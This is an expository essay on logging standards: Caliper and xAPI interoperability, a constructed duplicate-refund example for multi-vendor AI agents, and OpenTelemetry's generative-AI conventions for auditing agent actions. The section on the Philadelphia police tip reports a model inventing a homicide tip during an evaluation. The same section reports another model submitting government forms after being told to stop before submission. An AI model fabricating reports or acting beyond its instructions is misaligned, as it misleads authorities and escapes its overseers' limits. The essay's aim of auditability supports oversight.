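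According to Open edX's *Event Routing Backends*, every converted record includes the version of the software that converted it, a precaution that would suit an audit log. If the developers later correct the Graded event, an analyst can separate the records made before the correction from those made after.

### Attempts at agreement

ADL first tried to organize xAPI's own verbs. ADL Initiative's *xAPI Vocabulary Companion Specification Announced* (2016) describes two problems with ordinary words. Two words can mean the same thing, like "finished" and "completed", and one word can have two meanings, as when a person passes an exam or passes a building.

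xAPI identifies each verb by a web identifier, which deals with "passed" as long as each meaning has its own identifier. "Finished" and "completed" are harder. Software sees two identifiers, and somebody has to declare that they are equivalent. ADL's 2015 paper had suggested linked-data tools for this, including a property called "sameAs". A working group then produced a companion specification and a primer for people who publish verbs.

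The two standards bodies began to talk in 2016, and on 15 August more than fifty people met at Utah Valley University to compare Caliper and xAPI. *xAPI/Caliper Next Generation* (Smythe, 2016) reports an initial survey. Of those who answered, 66% had adopted only xAPI, 10% only Caliper, 10% both and 14% neither. Half thought the standards solved the same problem, and 20% thought they solved different ones. On convergence, 53% were in favour, 12% against and 33% unsure, while 78% wanted a mapping between the data models. The slides don't state how many people answered, so the figures are only a rough guide to opinion among people who already cared about the subject.

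The meeting had no power to decide anything. In its summary, 1EdTech said that the standards were "NOT equivalent" and that adopters should choose according to need. It suggested that each standard could use the other's verbs, and listed formal processes for changing vocabularies as a key area for joint work. In its report of the day, 1EdTech said the two sides were committed to exploring a unified path, which might mean some alignment or even convergence.

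By October, the tone was more cautious. Rob Abel, 1EdTech's chief executive, wrote in a comment under Feldstein's *Recommended Viewing* (2016), a blog post about the two standards, that the organisations had not agreed how to proceed, or whether to. Both wanted to keep moving and to protect the investment in their installed base. That is understandable for standards bodies, but it leaves little room for a change that would force existing products to alter their records. Four years later, Kitto and colleagues expected both standards to remain in use for the foreseeable future.

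International standards bodies took up the mapping problem instead. *Information technology for learning, education and training* (ISO/IEC TS 20748-3, 2020) gives guidelines for mapping both the meaning and the syntax of formats, with Caliper and xAPI as its reference cases. It repeats the 2016 comparison with few changes, and about half of its 41 pages are use cases. ISO/IEC confirmed the document in September 2023. Because it only offers guidance, two vendors can read it and still choose different mappings.

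### Norway's AVT project

The most detailed evidence from a trial with several vendors comes from Norway's Activity data for Assessment and Adaptation (AVT) project, which first ran from August 2017 to May 2019 with nine vendors and four Oslo schools. It aimed to combine records from different learning tools so that schools could adapt work to each student. For *Enriching context descriptions for enhanced LA scalability* (2021), Samuelsen, Chen and Wasson interviewed eight people involved in the project, including project leaders, developers, technical advisers and vendors.

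AVT used xAPI mainly because a Norwegian standards committee had already chosen it. Interviewees who knew the committee's reasons mentioned xAPI's openness and flexibility. One adviser added that Caliper had seemed less mature, less well documented, and better suited to the US education system.

That openness made extra work. The two advisers helped write example statements for vendors to copy, and they wanted to include each student's school. xAPI has several places for such context. One of them sorts related activities under "grouping", "category" and "other", and neither adviser was sure how these differed. One told the researchers, "Grouping… I don't really know what that means, really."

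In the end they recorded the school under "grouping", as an activity, even though they knew it wasn't one. They did this because learning record stores could search for activities, while searching extension fields would have required extra software. Anyone who later reads those statements without knowing the reason could be misled.

The project loosened its format rules to get more data, but only one of the nine vendors delivered any in xAPI format. The team combined that vendor's data with results from Oslo's maths tests, but no student appeared in both. Although the systems had accepted each other's format, the combined data couldn't show anything about a single learner across two tools.

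The scores would have been hard to compare anyway, because Oslo's came from tests and the vendor's came from a practice tool. A student who scores 80% in practice may have had hints or several tries, so that score can mean something different from 80% on a test, even when both are recorded in the same field and on the same scale.

When asked about making statements fit with other companies' data, a representative of the vendor that did deliver data said, "As a vendor this is not something we care about." The people who used the data would have to make it fit together. Project leaders and developers were mostly satisfied that xAPI could describe what they needed, but the advisers, who had worked on the meaning of the statements, saw several problems. This suggests that people who only copy a template may not notice where its meaning is unclear.

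Eight interviews about one project can't show how common these failures are, but an earlier review by the same researchers suggests that successes were rare. They searched for higher-education studies that used either standard to combine data from several sources, and found a few for xAPI and none for Caliper. Some institutions may have combined data this way without publishing anything about it.

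In *Implementing enriched context descriptions for efficient scaling of learning analytics*, Samuelsen, Chen and Wasson (2026) then wrote and tested a stricter xAPI profile for schools as a remedy. The profile sorts context under six headings, such as class, platform and device. It also makes some fields compulsory and restricts their values. For example, a grade must be a whole number, and a battery level must be between 0 and 1.

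In November and December 2022, three technical experts each rewrote an existing statement to fit the profile. They scored 5.83, 5.83 and 5.33 out of 6. These scores show that specialists could follow the new rules, but all three had worked on AVT. They also used fictitious values for data that the original statements lacked, so a high score does not show that a statement accurately recorded what happened. The test stopped once the statements were written, so it did not establish whether the profile would help anyone combine data from different tools.

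The experts' comments are more useful than their scores. Two experts described a trade-off in making fields compulsory. One said that "the more things that are required, the more interoperability", but that real situations become harder to accommodate. A vendor that has no value for a compulsory field can drop the statement or invent a value, and in an audit log either would be worse than a field marked "unknown".

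Two experts also found "grade" ambiguous. A validator can confirm that a grade is a whole number, but not whether 7 is a school year or a mark. One expert noted that very few tools could check a statement against a profile's templates, and Samuelsen and colleagues had already found that two of ADL's own tools gave different results on whether the profile could contain certain line breaks.

### The case for asking less of vendors

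Kitto and colleagues accept that requiring few fields is sensible because it makes adoption easier. If Caliper had required a course, a readable name and a learning objective in every event, fewer vendors might have implemented it, and universities would have received more data in private formats, which is harder to collect than sparse events in a common format.

They also doubt that anyone needs a complete mapping between Caliper and xAPI. They suggest starting with the events that products send, because most products use only a small part of either standard. This seems right for learning analytics, since a mapping for "view" events alone would have covered three-quarters of the 10 million records. It is riskier for auditing AI agents, where the disputed event is often a rare one, such as a payment or a deleted file.

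Two of the three experts in the 2022 test thought that vendors could get consistent data by following the same rules within the existing format, or that someone could process the statements afterwards. The first option depends on vendors cooperating, which only one in nine had managed in AVT's first phase.

Vocabularies seem to have worked better when their designers started from the questions they wanted to answer. In one Australian project, researchers decided what they wanted to know about learning on social media, then wrote common xAPI definitions for several sites. Kitto and colleagues claim that this "Connected Learning recipe" produced far more useful data than connecting the sites one at a time would have. Kitto worked on the project, and the paper includes no measured comparison. However, Samuelsen and colleagues single out the project as one of very few studies to combine xAPI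 data from several sources and report the lessons. One lesson was that the project needed context data, which xAPI makes optional.

The University of Michigan took a similar approach on a smaller scale. According to a 2017 article in EDUCAUSE Review, the university's engineering college wanted to show instructors which parts of a lecture students watched again. The university chose a few interactions to record in Caliper, including starting, pausing, resuming and ending a lecture. It had not yet built the analysis when the article appeared, so the article describes a sensible design but offers little evidence of how well it worked.

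If the vendor of a writing tool starts from clicks, the tool might record how long a student had it open and how many words the student wrote. Researchers who study writing are more interested in how the student builds an argument, which they could work out from the text. Kitto and colleagues had seen few vendors include the text in either Caliper or xAPI data.

### Technical and commercial causes

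Some of these failures have technical causes. Much click data comes from logs designed for debugging, and a developer fixing a crash needs to know that a page loaded, not what it was meant to teach. Products that manage their own accounts don't share student identifiers by default. AVT called a school an activity because learning record stores had poor search. No format check can determine whether two vendors mean the same thing by a score.

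Other causes are commercial. In EDUCAUSE Review, technology managers from Berkeley and Michigan suggested that vendors rushing to release a product leave out features that don't seem vital. They also offered what they called a more cynical view, that some vendors might obstruct the sharing of usage data because they hoped to make money from it later or sell customers the tools to analyse it. They named no vendor that had done so, and Kitto and colleagues believe that most vendors act in good faith.

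Ordinary business priorities may explain more. Work on a standard takes time and doesn't produce a feature a company can release. Product teams also tend to judge their success by figures such as monthly active users and traffic, so that's the data they already collect.

Institutions buying software usually treated data formats as "nice to have", behind ease of use and integration with existing systems. Some asked for Caliper and others asked the same vendor for xAPI, which raised the vendor's costs. If customers only ask for a certificate, a vendor has little reason to fill in optional fields. Companies that assemble AI agents from several vendors' parts could easily make the same mistake.

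Kitto and colleagues advise institutions to name the profiles they expect and insist on individual events instead of totals. They also recommend inspecting a sample before buying, ideally by having an analyst try to build a simple display from it. They had often seen vendors promise "all the data" and customers discover after buying that there was much less. Institutions can also negotiate together, as Unizin's members do in the US and universities in Britain have done through Jisc, an education technology body.

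Better contracts would probably have helped with the 10 million records, since a buyer can require a vendor to include the course and the type of object in every "view" event. They would have done less for the video data, because even if a contract required a Started event, the buyer and all its vendors would still have to agree on when a video has started, and somebody would have to check the events against what students did.

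## A three-vendor AI deployment written as Caliper-style events

This section uses a constructed example. A customer buys a $40 kettle from an online shop, finds it broken and asks the shop's chat assistant for a refund. Three vendors supply the software. Vendor A's coordinating agent handles the conversation and delegates the refund to vendor B's refund agent. B's agent calls a tool on vendor C's payment server, which sends $40 to the customer's card, but C's reply never arrives. B's software waits thirty seconds and tries again. C sends another $40, bringing the total to $80, and this time its reply arrives. B's agent then tells A's agent that the refund succeeded.

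Each vendor logs its part as an actor, an action and an object:

| Log | Time | Actor | Action | Object | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00:00 | Coordinating agent | Delegated | Refund of $40 for order 5521 | – |
| B | 10:00:01 | Refund agent | Called | C's refund tool, $40 | Timed out |
| B | 10:00:32 | Refund agent | Called | C's refund tool, $40 | Succeeded, payment P-902 |
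| C | 10:00:03 | Payment server | Paid | $40 to card ending 4417 | Payment P-901 |
| C | 10:00:33 | Payment server | Paid | $40 to card ending 4417 | Payment P-902 |

All five records are accurate, and no delegation, call or payment is missing. But if the shop asks each vendor how many refunds there were, it gets three different answers. A's log shows one refund. B's log shows two calls and one success, so a careful analyst at B would answer "one or two". C's log shows two refunds, which matches the money paid out, but C can't tell that anything went wrong because a customer who had returned two kettles would leave the same pair of payments.

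### Joining the five records

To find the mistake, somebody has to link A's one delegation to C's two payments, but the order number appears only in A's log and the card number only in C's. If the shop issues few refunds, matching amounts and times might be enough. But if it has recalled the kettle and is refunding $40 to each of three hundred customers that morning, the payments at 10:00:03 and 10:00:33 could belong to two different people.

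B's log contains the reference for only one of the payments, P-902, which came in the reply to the successful call. The other reference, P-901, was in the reply that never arrived, so the fault that caused the duplicate payment also removed B's only link to P-901.

Caliper's identifiers wouldn't fix this. The two payments are rightly two events, each with its own `id`. A session identifier would tie everything to one conversation, but a customer can ask for two legitimate refunds in the same conversation. 1EdTech's list of standard event properties includes none that identifies the larger operation an event belongs to, or an earlier event that led to it. The closest is the optional `referrer`, which usually names the application or resource the actor came from. C could put B's agent there, but the value would be the same for every refund B's agent ordered.

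The five records need a shared operation identifier, one label for one intended piece of work, such as "refund $40 for order 5521, once". A would create it when delegating, B would copy it into every call, and C would copy it into every payment. Each request has to carry the identifier because replies can get lost. C's server could also check the identifier before paying and reject duplicates, which would help the shop more than any log.

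The vendors would still have to agree on what counts as one operation. If B's software created a new identifier for each call, the duplicate would look like a separate refund. If A's software used one identifier for a whole conversation, a customer who returned a kettle and a toaster would seem to have been overpaid.

### Request, dispatch, completion or effect

Suppose the vendors now share an identifier and one verb, Refunded. The verb could refer to any of four moments:

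| Meaning of "Refunded" | What happens | Times in the example | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A's agent asks for the refund | 1 | A and B |
| Dispatch | B's software sends a call to C | 2 | B |
| Completion | C's server makes the payment | 2 | C |
| Effect | Money reaches the customer's account | 2, perhaps days later | The customer's bank |

A vocabulary needs a separate verb for each moment, and a vendor should use only the verbs for moments its own software can observe. B can observe that it sent a call and whether a reply came back, so it shouldn't log Refunded. None of the three vendors can observe the effect, because even C's Paid event means only that C sent the money, and the bank could still reject it.

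The same rule applies to recording the time-out. "Unknown" would be accurate. A developer could easily log the call as "failed" instead, which would be false because the payment went through. Caliper's standard event properties don't include an outcome, so a vendor would have to put the outcome in an extension field or leave it out.

A smaller problem is that a Caliper event has only one `eventTime`, and B's unanswered call lasted thirty seconds. If B's software records the end time, the call appears in the log at 10:00:31, 28 seconds after the payment it caused.

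### Whether a retry is a new action

If every retry counts as a new action, an agent that resends a failed order lookup five times seems to have done six times the work. If retries are merged with the original call, B's log shows only one call, and an analyst can't tell from it that C might have paid twice. It's better to record each attempt separately, with the same operation identifier and an attempt number, so that an analyst can count either attempts or operations. Caliper already numbers a student's attempts at a quiz.

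Vendors would also need a rule for what counts as a retry. After the time-out, B's software might resend the call automatically, or it might pass the error back to the model, which then requests the payment again. B's log would contain the same two records either way. An auditor would want to ask B's engineers about a setting if the resend was automatic, and to read the model's context if it wasn't.

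The model could also respond to the time-out by trying something else, such as issuing $40 of store credit. The tool and its arguments would be different, but the agent would still be attempting the refund that A asked for. A rule that recognised retries by their identical arguments would miss this one, and the customer would receive both a $40 card refund and $40 of store credit.

### Who the actor is

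In Caliper, an "agent" is any person, organisation or piece of software that can act. The specification describes an event's actor as the agent who initiated the event, while 1EdTech's implementation guide describes the actor as the one who performs the action. When a student pauses a video, both descriptions fit the student. In the refund case, the customer started the process, A's agent passed it on, B's agent made the call and C's server moved the money. C's payment events name C's server as the actor, which performed the payment but didn't initiate it.

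There are at least four candidates for the actor in B's calls. The model wrote the request, but the same model might serve a thousand other companies' agents, and B's software controlled whether the request would run. Vendor B is a valid choice because Caliper accepts organisations as actors, but B may run dozens of agents. The customer asked for the money, but naming the customer would repeat Open edX's mistake of recording students as having graded their own answers.

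B's refund agent is the best choice for the actor field, since it combines the model's output with the settings and permissions that turned that output into a payment request. The event can list the model and the company as details of the agent, and a separate field can identify whoever the agent was acting for, though that field doesn't prove that the person authorised the refund. Recording the agent as the actor doesn't stop a shop from pursuing the company for its $40.

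What vendors record as the actor matters less than whether they all record the same kind of thing. If one vendor names the model, another the agent and a third the company, all their events can be valid, but a count of actions per actor will be meaningless.

### How fine an event should be

During those 34 seconds, B's agent might have made three model calls, looked up the order, checked the refund policy and called C twice. Its software would also have exchanged dozens of network messages. Recording only a single "refund handled" event would leave out the duplicate, but recording an event for every network message would make it hard to find.

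A workable test is to record two steps separately if one can happen without the other. C's payment happened without B receiving a reply, so a single "call completed" event can't record both. But if C's server creates the payment and its reference number in a single database transaction, which either happens in full or not at all, one event is enough.

This test helps determine how finely to divide the actions a vocabulary covers, but not which actions it should cover. A vocabulary for refunds might leave out order lookups, since they change nothing. Reading a patient's file in a hospital also changes nothing, but it may be the action an auditor is asking about.

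### Refusals and actions not taken

After the time-out, B's agent could have asked C whether the payment had gone through, then stopped once C confirmed that it had. That would have been the best decision available, but a log of payment calls would show only one call that timed out. An auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had checked or given up.

Skipped, one of 1EdTech's examples of a Caliper action, records something a person didn't do. It works for a quiz because the quiz lists the questions the student could answer. An agent's possible actions have no such list, so a log could include a skipped refund for every customer who didn't ask for one. A vocabulary should therefore record an action not taken only when there was a definite request or proposal. For example, B's agent might decline A's request, B's software might block a call that the model had proposed, or a human supervisor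 might withhold approval.

An agent's refusal and a blocked call need different records because different parties made the decision. Suppose one agent declines fifty improper refunds, and another tries to pay all fifty but has every call blocked. Neither pays out anything, but the shop has much more reason to worry about the second agent.

Refusals will probably be harder to count than payments. A model may decline by writing "I can't refund this without a photo of the damage", without calling any tool. A person or another program has to decide whether this is a refusal or a request for evidence, and two vendors could reasonably decide differently.

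### Testing the "purposeful action" definition

1EdTech defines an event as resulting from a "purposeful action" by the actor, and an action as something done "to accomplish a purpose". This definition fits a student who highlights a passage. It also fits A's delegation, if a program working towards an assigned goal can have a purpose.

The extra $40 payment that the shop is trying to find fits the definition badly, because nobody wanted it. A strict reading would leave it out. A looser reading could include it if we say the purpose of C's server was to carry out its instructions, but then almost everything software does would count as purposeful. Caliper doesn't follow the strict reading, since it lets a program be the actor when a student's log-in session times out.

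A vocabulary for agents should drop purpose from the definition. An event could record that an identified person or program requested, attempted, carried out or declined a specified operation. The log can still include the customer's message and A's instructions to B as evidence of what the agent was asked to do. An auditor can read them without relying on the vendor's account of why the agent acted.

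### A minimal "agent action" profile

The profile below is an untested proposal based on the refund example. It contains enough to answer the question about refunds and little else.

| Field | Rule in the profile | Does Caliper 1.2 have it? |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | Identifies this record | Yes |
| `eventTime` | The moment the step began | Yes, without a rule for steps that take time |
| `actor` | The running software or person that took the step, with a version for software | Yes, but the version is optional |
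| `action` | Delegated, Dispatched, Executed or Refused | The field exists; these four definitions are new |
| `object` | What the operation concerns, here the order | The field exists; a type for orders is new |
| `generated` | Anything the step created, here the payment | The field exists; a type for payments is new |
| `operation` | The identifier shared by every event in one intended piece of work | New |
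| `attempt` | 1 for the first try, then 2, and so on | New for events |
| `outcome` | Succeeded, failed or unknown, as far as the actor's software could tell | New |
| `amount` | The sum requested or paid | New |

B's unanswered call would look like this, leaving out the line that links to the published definitions:

```json
{
  "id": "urn:uuid:8f1d2c34-6a7b-4e59-9c01-3b5d7e9f2a46",
  "type": "AgentActionEvent",
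  "profile": "AgentActionProfile",
  "eventTime": "2026-10-05T10:00:01.000Z",
  "actor": {
    "id": "urn:example:vendor-b:refund-agent",
    "type": "SoftwareApplication",
    "version": "3.2"
  },
  "action": "Dispatched",
  "object": "urn:example:order:5521",
  "operation": "urn:example:refund:7731",
  "attempt": 1,
  "outcome": "Unknown",
  "amount": { "value": 40, "currency": "USD" }
}
```

With all five events in this form, an analyst can collect everything labelled refund 7731 and subtract the amount in the Delegated event from the total of the Executed events:

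($40 + $40) − $40 = $40 overpaid

The shop can then see that A requested one refund, B made two attempts, and C made two payments. If C also copies the attempt number, the analyst can trace payment P-901 to the call that B recorded as unknown.

A new profile could add these fields and actions to Caliper without a new version of the standard, as the library profile did. Until then, vendors would have to put the new fields in `extensions`.

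The calculation fails if C leaves out `operation`, so the profile would have to require that field from all three vendors. C may object, because it probably serves many customers who don't use AI agents. The calculation would also miss a refund that A's agent delegated twice by mistake, because each delegation would have its own operation identifier and one correct payment. The analyst would have to compare the payments with the price of the order to find the error.

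The `amount` field suits payments but few other tool calls. An email tool would need fields for the recipient and message, and a database tool would need one for the query. Vendors can agree on the fields that all tool calls share much more easily than on those specific to each tool.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In a real case from July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. The problem was entirely in the contents of the submission. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the time as 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic had the model "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", one of which had the tip form.

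Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. The company judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact".

The submission would be simple to record as a Caliper-style event. The actor is the agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, the action is Submitted, the object is the tip form, and the time is 03:27 on 19 July in universal time, which Caliper uses. The event would conform to the format and accurately record what happened.

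Suppose a real witness had asked an assistant built on the same model to send the police an account of that night. The event could be identical to the one for the false tip, apart from its identifiers and time. The proposed profile would add an operation, an attempt number and an outcome, but none of these would distinguish the true tip from the false one. Even the full text might not, because a real witness might also write "I recall seeing someone matching the description", as the model did.

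The best evidence would be the complete context the model had before it submitted the form. A language model hasn't been to Philadelphia, so it could have had a basis for the tip only if it was passing on somebody's account. If the context contains the instruction to make up example tasks and the text of the webpage, but no account from a witness, then the model invented the tip. The context must be complete for this inference to hold, because a genuine tip would look invented if the witness's message were missing.

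A copy of the webpage from that night would also help. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), an anonymous site's summary of Anthropic's report, the page included no description of the perpetrator, so the "description" in the tip referred to nothing. The model also left the name and contact fields empty. This is weak evidence against the tip because real witnesses often want to stay anonymous, although this tip asked the police to get in touch.

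If a tip did come from a witness, the agent's log could show that the agent had passed it on accurately, but finding out whether the witness was right would require a police investigation.

A record of the rules in force wouldn't have exposed the false tip either. According to the report, as quoted by ABC News, Anthropic had barred Claude from signing in to sites, opening accounts, giving out personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". An automatic check for forbidden actions could have let the tip through unless somebody had already classed false information as destructive. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions another case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. In that case, the instruction and a single Submitted event would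 show that the model had gone too far, whatever it wrote in the forms.

The tip's outcome also depends on whose records one reads. Anthropic's software could have logged a successful submission, but on the police side the tip was marked as spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the submission, and told the police on 7 October, according to the police. (Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's report gives 8 October.) Fortune reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records.

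A shared vocabulary could have made the tip easier to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much work a search can take without one. The company was looking for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. An earlier, much smaller search had missed some transcripts with internet access.

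If the software around each agent had logged a Submitted event for every form sent to an outside website, with the site's address, Anthropic could have used one query to list the forms sent to police departments. Somebody would still have had to read each form in context to discover that the tip was false.

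## OpenTelemetry's vocabulary for AI agents

The closest equivalent to Caliper for AI agents comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives software a common way to report its activity to monitoring tools. Engineers mostly use it on web services, for instance to find which of several programs made a page load slowly. According to CNCF (2026), OpenTelemetry merged two earlier projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, and has become the default way for modern applications to emit traces, metrics and logs.

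The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts OpenTelemetry and gave it "graduated" status, the foundation's top level, in May 2026. The project has an elected Governance Committee (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Special interest groups write the technical rules, and the group for generative AI started in early 2024. By then, several makers of monitoring tools had invented their own names for the same data, as Zach Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, recounts in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (2026).

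OpenTelemetry separates how records are sent from what they mean. A protocol called OTLP carries records between systems, and "semantic conventions" define the names that may appear in them. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that two teams can both send valid data and still disagree about what a model call is.

### Spans for models, agents and tools

The conventions for generative AI build on spans. A span has a name, a start, an end and an identifier. It usually also has the identifier of a parent span, the larger step it belongs to. Four operations cover most of what an agent does:

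| Operation | What the span covers |
|---|---|
| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service |
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent |
| `chat` | One model call |
| `execute_tool` | One run of a tool |

Wang lists others, including planning, retrieval and memory operations.

Each span carries attributes, which are named values. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only two of them, the operation and the provider, for every model call. Others are required only under a stated condition. For example, a failed call must include an error type. The rest are either recommended or "opt-in", meaning the software leaves them out unless someone turns them on.

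The provider attribute is weak evidence of whose model was used, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and the monitoring code may not know which provider is behind the address. The attribute therefore only has to reflect the code's "best knowledge". Two other attributes record the model requested and the model that answered, a distinction the TRACE framework also made. The second must be the exact name of the model used, but it is only recommended, so a conforming record can omit it.

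The conventions include fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, and for a tool's name and type. Each tool call can have its own identifier. There are also fields for the number of input and output tokens, the fragments of text that models process and providers usually bill for.

A span also has a "kind". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends `CLIENT` when an agent runs as a remote service and allows `INTERNAL` when it runs in the same process as its caller. An auditor can use the kind as a rough guide to where to look for more records, because a client span suggests that another system, perhaps another company's, has its own log of the same run.

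### Trace context

Vendors can link their spans only if they share identifiers, and OpenTelemetry passes these along with each request. The main one is a short text value called `traceparent`, defined by W3C, the web standards body:

```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

The first part is the format's version. The second part identifies the whole trace, and the third identifies the caller's current span. The final digits include a flag for whether the caller is recording the trace. When a service receives this value, it copies the trace identifier into its own span and records the caller's span as its parent.

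For tools reached through MCP, the value travels inside the request, in a field called `_meta`. Several implementations already did this informally. The project then standardized the names in its 28 July 2026 specification, so that a trace can follow a tool call from the host application through the server to whatever the server calls next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to the project's accepted proposal, inconsistent names would break traces. If one developer wrote `traceparent` and another wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, both would send the right value, but a receiver looking for one name would miss the value sent under the other.

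OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They define client and server spans, and attributes for the protocol version and the method called. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) notes that the MCP specification deprecates the protocol's own logging feature and directs developers to OpenTelemetry.

### The duplicate refund as a trace

Here is the kettle refund from the three-vendor example, assuming all three vendors follow the conventions and B's agent reaches C's payment server through MCP. The tree leaves out A's model calls and B's last one. The names and token counts are invented.

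```
invoke_agent refund-agent            A, client    10:00:00–10:00:34
└─ invoke_agent refund-agent         B, internal  10:00:00–10:00:34
   │    gen_ai.agent.version = "3.2"
   ├─ chat example-model             B, client    10:00:00–10:00:01
   │    gen_ai.provider.name = "example_ai"
   │    gen_ai.response.model = "example-model-2026-09"
   │    gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 1840
   │    gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 62
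   ├─ execute_tool issue_refund      B, internal  10:00:01–10:00:31
   │  │ gen_ai.tool.call.id = "call_81"
   │  │ error.type = "timeout"
   │  └─ tools/call issue_refund     C, server    10:00:03
   └─ execute_tool issue_refund      B, internal  10:00:32–10:00:33
      │ gen_ai.tool.call.id = "call_81"
      └─ tools/call issue_refund     C, server    10:00:33
```

This is much better evidence than the five unconnected records. C's first span has B's first call as its parent, even though C's reply never arrived, because the request carried the identifier. The timed-out call has a start and an end, so it is clear which moment each time refers to. B's spans record the calls as B saw them and C's record the work C did, so dispatch and completion are recorded separately.

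The tree also helps show whether B's software resent the call by itself or the model asked for it again, which a reader couldn't tell from B's original log. Both attempts have the same tool call identifier, with no model call between them, so the software probably resent the call. If the model had asked again, there would normally be a second `chat` span and a new identifier.

MCP's own request numbers would not have linked the two attempts. Under the July 2026 changes listed by Model Context Protocol (2026), a client whose response stream breaks has to resend the call as a new request with a new number.

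The shop still needs a separate operation identifier, because a trace identifier, like a session identifier, could cover two separate refunds. If B's software queued the failed refund and retried it an hour later, the retry might start a new trace. C might also discard identifiers from outside its own systems and start a new trace, which the W3C format allows. Even with a shared identifier, someone still has to obtain C's spans from C.

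The biggest omission is the $40, because the conventions have no attribute for an amount of money. The figure would appear only in the tool's arguments, which software following the default settings does not record. The shop could see that the refund tool ran twice but not how much it paid out.

### Current status

Sources disagree about whether the conventions are stable. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reported on 22 June that the AI group had stabilized them that month, but OpenTelemetry's own pages don't support this. *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, written before the definitions moved to a new repository, gives their status as "Development". *Moved*, which directs readers to that repository, doesn't mention a stable version.

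The June change was a reorganization. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) explains that version 1.42.0 of the main conventions moved all the AI definitions, including those for MCP, to their own repository so that the AI group would not have to wait for the main release cycle. The old copies remain as stubs marked "deprecated", so a reader could make the opposite mistake and think OpenTelemetry had abandoned the definitions. Shah's article also presents `gen_ai.system` as part of the new standard, although OpenTelemetry had already replaced that attribute.

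Wang checked the new repository on 21 August 2026 and found the conventions still in Development, with no official release. A vendor that then claimed to follow "the OpenTelemetry standard for agents" was following a draft, and a buyer would have needed to ask which draft.

### Reading old records under new names

The draft has already changed in ways that affect stored logs. These examples come from OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of attributes:

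| Earlier name or value | Replacement |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.system` | `gen_ai.provider.name` |
| `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` |
| `gen_ai.usage.completion_tokens` | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |
| `xai`, as a provider | `x_ai` |
| `gen_ai.prompt` | No direct replacement |

A developer can handle a name change by updating the code and the dashboard together, since developers rarely need old debugging data. An auditor may have to search several years of records at once. If the auditor searched for every call to one provider using only the new name, the query would miss all the older records without producing an error. Groves describes the same fault in live dashboards, where a mismatched name produces a zero instead of a warning.

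A record's date is not enough to tell which names it uses. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry tells libraries that supported version 1.36 or earlier to keep emitting the old names unless an operator changes a setting. In May 2026, according to Groves, the project's own Python library still defaulted to names derived from version 1.28. Two services in one company could therefore both follow OpenTelemetry's guidance and still write different names at the same time.

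OpenTelemetry usually handles changes to its conventions with a schema URL, an address sent with the data to identify which version the data follows. In June 2026, the new repository's introduction had only "TODO" under its schema URL heading. Until that changes, an organisation that must keep agent logs for years should store a copy of the definitions with them, along with the version of the library that wrote each record. It should also keep the original logs and translate only copies, because a faulty translation can't be undone without the originals.

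A table like the one above can convert most renamed attributes. It is harder to notice when two libraries use the same name differently. Under the current rule, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` should include tokens that the provider served from a cache. If one library follows this rule and another leaves out cached tokens, adding their figures gives a meaningless total, and no validator will detect the error.

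### Privacy and the missing content

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that telemetry from AI software normally includes model names, token counts and durations, but leaves out prompts and tool arguments because they can contain sensitive data. In VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant, one setting turns on monitoring and a second adds such content. OpenTelemetry's attributes for instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results carry warnings about sensitive information.

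Leaving prompts out by default is sensible for monitoring, because many engineers can usually search a company's monitoring data and the company often sends it to an outside supplier. If a hospital's agent recorded its prompts there, people investigating a slow server would be able to see patients' details.

It is a poor default for an audit. For the confidential email, the default trace would show that a tool called `send_email` ran, how long it took and that no error was reported. It would omit the recipient, the text and the customer data, so the rule about approving emails that contain customer data would be undecidable in the sense Nian and colleagues use. Changing the setting later can't recover the content, and few companies will know in advance which run someone will dispute.

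AAIF advises developers to store metadata first and record raw content only for sampled runs, failures or a deliberate debugging session. That would help with the refund, where a call timed out. It would probably miss the confidential email, because the email was sent without a software error. AAIF warns that agents' failures often produce no exception and don't show up on the dashboard.

One way to keep some evidence without putting the text in the trace is to store a hash of the text. If the company later produces an email and claims the agent sent it, the auditor can hash that email and compare the two hashes. But the hash is useless if nobody kept the email, because it can't reveal what the email said.

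Hashes are also weak protection for short or predictable values. If a tool's argument is a customer's email address, anyone with the customer list can hash every address on it and look for a match. A hash computed with a secret key prevents this, but then the auditor needs the key holder's cooperation.

For documents that an agent retrieves, AAIF suggests recording their identifiers, their versions or timestamps, and which ones entered the prompt. This takes little storage and reveals little of what the documents contain. Someone reading the log later can look up the text of a published policy if the company keeps old versions, but can't recover the text of a web page that has since changed.

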